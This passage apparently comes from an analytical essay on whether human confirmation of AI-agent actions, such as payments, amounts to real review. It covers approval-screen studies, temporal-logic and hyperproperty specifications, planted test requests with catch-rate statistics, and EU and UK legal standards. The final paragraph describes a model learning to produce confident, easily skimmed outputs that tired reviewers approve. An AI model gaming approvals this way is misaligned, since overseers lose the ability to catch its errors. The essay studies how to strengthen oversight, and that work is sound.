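| Ledger screen (Hossain and colleagues) | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s per decision | none |
| Every action separately (Yan) | 59.6% | 5.9% | 142.1 s in total | none |
| Own standing rules (Yan) | 39.6% | at least 2.9% | 128.8 s in total | binding, freshness and single use, for "allow" rules |
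| Whole plans | no figure | no figure | one decision per plan | binding, and often the time limit and single use |
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | 89% | 0.4% in an earlier version | no wait for a person | who confirmed |

Of these remedies, only the ledger stopped more harmful actions while leaving the decision with a person and the formal rule intact. Most of its benefit, though, came from information that a plain log also provides. It also slows each decision, so a firm can't use it for all of them.

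Automated review has the best figures, but they come from the company that sells it, and it replaces the person's confirmation with a model's. A firm could combine the two by having the classifier handle routine calls and reserving a small set of high-stakes actions for a person with a ledger screen. Ana would then have time to read each card. None of these studies tested this combination, though, and participants in Yan's third group approved nearly half of the actions they should have refused, even though they had only ten prompts to answer.

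## Whether a specification can require real review

A better screen can raise the share of harmful requests that people refuse, but it cannot guarantee that Ana reads any particular card. A firm might therefore want a clause that blocks any payment that nobody has really reviewed. Two runs show why the events recorded so far cannot support such a clause.

| Time | Recorded event | First run | Second run |
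|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | shown(k1, a) | Ana compares the card with the invoice | Ana is on the phone |
| 10:01 | confirm(ana, k1, a) | She approves because everything matches | She clicks without reading |
| 10:02 | act(k1, a) | S17 receives 480 euros | S17 receives 480 euros |

The argument has four steps:

1. A trace property depends only on the recorded events and their times.
2. Both runs have the same events at the same times.
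3. Every trace property therefore accepts both runs or rejects both.
4. A property that rejects both would block a payment that Ana reviewed properly. Any property that lets her careful approval through also lets the careless one through.

The payment was correct, so the outcome is also the same in both runs. If the card had shown a wrong amount, such as 4,800 euros, Ana would have refused in the first run and approved in the second. A log does not contain this difference because it records only what happened.

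*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by classifying human involvement by its causal role. A mandatory sign-off is a "gate" because nothing happens without it, and it remains a gate even when it becomes routine. But two people in the same causal role can differ in whether they form their own judgment. Someone who has to click "approve" on every decision and does so without judgment is part of the process without overseeing it.

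### Comparing several runs

One solution is to judge the whole system instead of a single run. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) model a system as the set of all its possible traces. A hyperproperty is a condition on that set, so it can relate one trace to another. Their main example is noninterference, a secrecy rule that commands from users with high clearance must not affect what other users see. The rule allows a trace only if the system could also produce a matching trace without those commands.

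Real review requires the opposite, because the content of the request must affect Ana's answer. HyperLTL, a logic that Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, describes, adds "for every trace" and "there is a trace" to ordinary temporal logic. In simplified notation, the requirement could be

∀π ∃π′ (approved(π) → same(π, π′) ∧ harmful(π′) ∧ refused(π′))

For every run π in which Ana approves the request, there must be a possible run π′ that matches π until the request, but in which the request is harmful and she refuses it. The system has such a run if Ana reads her cards, but not if she always clicks "approve".

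The formula expresses the right idea, but a monitor cannot check it on Ana. Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who may restart the system at any time and collect several partial runs, but nobody can restart Ana at 10:00 with no memory of the first card. Even with many runs, the monitor might never reach a verdict. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) points out that for some hyperproperties, no finite observation is conclusive. Here, the missing partner π′ for a run π could still appear later, and so could a new run π that has no partner.

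The formula is also too weak because it requires only that a refusal be possible. Ana could satisfy it by accidentally refusing one harmful request in a thousand.

A statistical requirement, such as "Ana refuses at least 80% of harmful requests", avoids this weakness. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a similar rule, that a system's mean response time over all its runs must stay below one second. This is a hyperproperty because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on all the other runs. No violation of the rule is permanent, since enough fast responses later can always bring the mean back down. A required refusal rate with no deadline has the same problem, which a firm can solve by specifying the number of requests or the period over which the rate is measured.

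| | Single-trace monitor | Comparison of runs | Statistical requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | One log | Several runs from the same starting point | Answers to many requests |
| Has to know which requests are harmful | No | Yes | Yes |
| When it reaches a verdict | Before each action | Possibly never | At the end of the period |

"Ana refused at least 16 of this year's 20 test requests" is a trace property if one log covers the whole year and marks the harmful requests. This is consistent with the argument about identical traces, because a careless reviewer could produce the same log, though only by extraordinary luck if she also approved nearly all the safe requests. The result describes Ana's work over the year, so the monitor still cannot use it to decide whether she read the card for S17.

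### Steps that software can check

A firm can also add events to the trace that usually accompany careful reading. For a minimum reading time r, the clause is

G ∀u ∀k ∀a (confirm(u, k, a) → O[r,∞) shown(k, a))

so that the card must have appeared at least r before the click. Other steps work in the same way.

| Added step | What it rules out | How to satisfy it without attention |
|---|---|---|
| Wait ten seconds before approving | Reflex clicks | Look at something else for ten seconds |
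| Open the invoice | Approving from the card alone | Open it and close it again |
| Retype the amount | Approving without looking at the amount | Copy the digits from the card |
| Give a reason | Approvals without any explanation | Write "looks fine" or paste a model's text |
| Get a second approver | Reliance on a single person | Both click, each trusting the other to have read the card |

The argument about identical traces also applies to each of these steps, because a careful and a careless person can leave the same record of waiting, clicking or typing. The steps can still help if some people start reading because they have to wait, but time alone is weak evidence of review. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers with the plain prompt took a median of 16 seconds and still approved more than half of the harmful requests.

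*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers document their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and that someone audit a sample of the agreements. The audit matters because a form with filled-in but unchecked fields, which *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) calls "a stamp with more boxes", is little evidence of real review.

A second approver helps only if the two people judge independently. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's tester study, two independent reviewers would together stop about 25% of harmful requests. If they overlook the same things, or if each relies on the other, the second approval may add nothing.

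The most useful added step requires information that the card does not contain. Suppose Ana has to read the amount on the supplier's invoice and enter it before the software shows her the agent's request:

G ∀u ∀k ∀s ∀x (confirm(u, k, pay(s, x)) → O (entered(u, k, x) ∧ ¬O shown(k, pay(s, x))))

If she enters 480 but the agent has requested 4,800, the monitor blocks the approval, even if she clicks without looking at the card. To pass, she has to get the figure from somewhere other than the card. The clause covers only the amount, so it would not make her notice a new bank account. She would also pass if she took the figure from a forged invoice that matched the request.

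Some evidence for this kind of design comes from other uses of AI. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on an AI's recommendations when they had to decide before seeing them. But people liked and trusted the designs more when they didn't have to decide first, so a firm that introduces this requirement should expect complaints.

### Planted requests as a measurement

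A firm can test whether Ana's answers depend on what she is approving by planting harmful requests among the real ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding known-bad items or replays of near misses to the stream of approvals and counting how many the reviewers catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that an evaluation of oversight should measure whether people detect problems and intervene well, because having an approval button does not show that they do.

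The firm needs two rates:

- catch rate c = planted harmful requests refused ÷ planted harmful requests
- wrongful refusal rate w = safe requests refused ÷ safe requests

The catch rate alone can be misleading. If Ana receives 1,000 safe requests a year and the firm adds 20 harmful ones, she could get a perfect score by refusing all 1,020.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Wrongful refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
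| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses 15% at random | 15% | 15% |
| Ana: refuses 3 of 20 harmful and 30 of 1,000 safe requests | 15% | 3% |

Someone who ignores the request when answering has the same expected rate in both columns, so the gap between c and w is the evidence of review. If Ana refused 3% of requests at random, she would have only about a 2% chance of refusing three or more of the 20 planted ones. Her result suggests that she looks at some cards, although she misses most of the planted requests.

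With 20 tests, the catch rate remains very uncertain. An exact 95% confidence interval for 3 refusals in 20 has these ends:

- At a true catch rate of 3.2%, she would refuse three or more with a probability of 2.5%.
- At a true catch rate of 37.9%, she would refuse three or fewer with a probability of 2.5%.

The data are therefore compatible with Ana catching anywhere from about 3% to 38% of the planted requests, so the firm can rule out a rate of half but cannot narrow it down much further. Estimating a rate of about 15% to within five percentage points would require roughly 200 planted requests, which would take ten years at 20 a year. Ten approvers could supply 200 results in one year, but these would estimate only the group's average rate.

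Showing that Ana meets a high standard is just as hard. If she caught 19 of 20, the lower end of the interval would be 75%, so the firm could not claim at this confidence level that she catches at least 80%. She would have to catch all 20, which would raise the lower end to 83%.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that Ana's attention stays the same all year. The result applies only to requests like the planted ones. A firm that plants payments to an obviously fake supplier will measure a higher catch rate than one that changes two digits of S17's bank account number.

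### Objections to planted requests

Tests add to the reviewer's load. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that review quality can fall when approval requests become too frequent or time-pressured. Twenty extra requests a year would take Ana about 11 minutes, even at the ledger screen's 33 seconds per decision. Two hundred would increase her requests by a fifth, which is harder to justify. Tests would also have to fit within the maximum load per reviewer that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes. It recommends that the system slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers when the queue exceeds that maximum.

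Reviewers may also learn to recognize the tests. If every planted request names an unknown supplier and arrives on a Monday, the measured catch rate will rise while the catch rate for real fraud stays the same. Replays of real near misses are harder to recognize, especially if someone outside the team chooses and schedules them.

Even good tests change what they measure, because they make Ana more alert, as happened with the players in the browser game. The extra alertness helps while testing continues, but it also leads her to refuse some legitimate payments, which is another reason to record w.

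Deception is a more serious objection. A firm can reduce the deception but not eliminate it by telling staff that tests take place without revealing which requests are tests. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend planting errors but warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could reuse the data to judge performance. They suggest following a missed test with a break, a change of task or retraining. If Ana's bonus depended on her score, she would have a reason to look for tests instead of bad payments.

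The tests must also be unable to do harm. Since Ana will probably approve some of them, the gateway has to refuse every planted request whatever her answer. With plant(k) recorded where neither Ana nor the agent can see it, the clause is

G ∀k ∀a (act(k, a) → ¬O plant(k))

A careful firm would also use a bank account of its own as the payee, in case this clause failed.

### Proposals for monitoring approval quality

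Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents weakens the skills people need to notice mistakes, because people practice those skills less as they leave more work to an automated system. They therefore want developers and employers to treat reviewers' attention as part of the system's design. Some of their proposals deliberately add friction, and others monitor how people review.

| Proposal | How it works | Evidence |
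|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | The reviewer records a view before seeing the agent's | Reduced reliance on AI advice in an earlier experiment |
| Reasoning probes | The screen asks, for example, what assumption the approval rests on | Based on earlier research, no test on agent approvals reported |
| Time signatures | Software looks for shorter reviews with unchanged approval rates | Based on earlier research, no test on agent approvals reported |
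| Override signatures | Software looks for a falling rate of disagreement | Based partly on a study of alert fatigue in a clinical system |
| Evidence-seeking signatures | Software checks whether reviewers ask for more information when more is at stake | New proposal, no test reported |
| Canaries | The firm plants known errors | Anthropic's tester study measured catch rates in this way |
| Style and fatigue analysis | Software checks whether the agent's style changes as reviewers tire | New proposal, no test reported |

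This position paper reports no experiments of its own. Even for canaries, the tester study shows only that they can reveal poor review. It did not test whether a break or retraining after a missed canary improves later decisions.

The signatures are ambiguous on their own. Ana may take less time because she has stopped reading, or because a better card, such as the ledger screen, lets her decide faster than she could with a log. She may disagree less often because she has given up or because the agent makes fewer mistakes. Planted requests can distinguish between these explanations, so a firm could use the signatures to decide when to plant them more often.

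A monitor can enforce some of the other proposals directly. For example, it can limit Ana to 30 approvals an hour or redirect her requests to a colleague after two hours. These limits work even when she is too tired to notice that she needs a break. They improve the conditions for review but don't require her to review anything.

Mitchell and colleagues also want to separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits from the approval. Baum and Laux explain that a person who has to act for the process to continue is causally part of the process and may lack the distance to oversee it. Ana is in this position if she wants her invoices off her desk. If the firm cannot find another reviewer for each payment, Baum and Laux suggest that someone independent review the overall pattern, which could include Ana's results on planted requests.

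### What the law requires of a reviewer

European law already distinguishes real review from token review. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Regulators do not accept that a company can avoid this restriction by having an employee click "approve" on each result. According to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), human participation must be active, not just symbolic. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

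The United Kingdom has now written this standard into its law. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection authority, lists what meaningful involvement entails. The table compares that list with the confirmation rule.

| Expected of the reviewer or firm | What a trace can establish |
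|---|---|
| Reviews the decision while it can still change | The confirmation came before the action |
| Has the authority to alter it | entitled(u, a), if the system also lets the reviewer refuse or edit |
| Has suitable training | A training record, which entitled(u, a) can require |
| Takes the relevant data into account | The screen displayed the data |
| Has an actual effect on the outcome | For a single approval, nothing |
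| Keeps a record of the involvement | The trace itself |

The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because they would leave some decisions unreviewed. Planted requests could therefore test reviewers but not replace their review of each case. In a draft impact assessment from May 2026, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

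Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, which includes interpreting the output, staying alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and overriding it. Baum and Laux consider this a better standard than Article 22 of the GDPR, which, as worded, depends only on whether a person took part in the decision. They think a well-prepared supervisor who can step in may protect people better than an employee who has to approve everything. The guidance on Article 22 narrows this difference by requiring the participation to be meaningful.

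Article 14 does not apply yet. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, under an amending regulation that the European Union adopted on 8 July 2026. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally must comply only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

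Ana's payments to a supplier would probably fall under neither article, but an agent that decides on loan applications could fall under both. These standards are stricter than any formula over the trace because an authority can consider training, workload, past refusals and test results. But they do not specify a minimum catch rate. Baum and Laux say such a threshold is difficult to set because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough". A firm that reports a catch rate of 15% would therefore still have to argue about whether its review is effective, but it could use that measurement in the argument.

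### What an inattentive approval still does

Requiring confirmation is arguably useful even if nobody reads the request, because it assigns responsibility, leaves a record and blocks the action until someone answers.

The specification does block actions while nobody answers. If the agent tries to pay S22 at three in the morning, the monitor blocks the payment, and this doesn't depend on anyone being attentive. The binding and single-use clauses also still apply, so one careless click permits only one exact payment. An agent deleting a thousand messages one at a time would need a thousand clicks, which even an inattentive person might question.

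But the protection lasts only until somebody answers. People in Yan's test approved many of the unrequested actions they were asked about, and for someone who approves everything, confirmation only delays the action. Other measures, for example a daily spending limit or a rule against payments at night, provide some of the same protection without asking anyone.

The claim about responsibility is weaker. The log identifies Ana as the person who approved the payment, and knowing this might make her more careful. Whether she deserves the blame depends on facts outside the log. If the card omitted the changed bank account, or if the firm gave her 300 requests a day and complained whenever she was slow, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the process. Her name in the log could then draw attention away from them. The ICO's criteria are a fairer test because they require that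 the reviewer had the authority, training and information to decide differently.

The record can help the firm find a wrong payment quickly, ask the bank to return it and identify other payments that Ana approved in the same hour. Most of this information would be available without her approval, though, since the gateway can log the payee, amount and time of every payment. The approval also records that someone using her credentials accepted the request at 10:01.

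A record of careless approvals can also do harm if people or programs treat it as evidence of good decisions. Mitchell and colleagues describe how a model trained with approvals as a sign of success can learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, because tired reviewers approve them. Those outputs then make careful review even less likely. They present this feedback loop as a risk and do not measure it. They propose checking approvals against an independent measure of review quality before training on them. A reviewer's catch rate on planted requests could serve as that measure.
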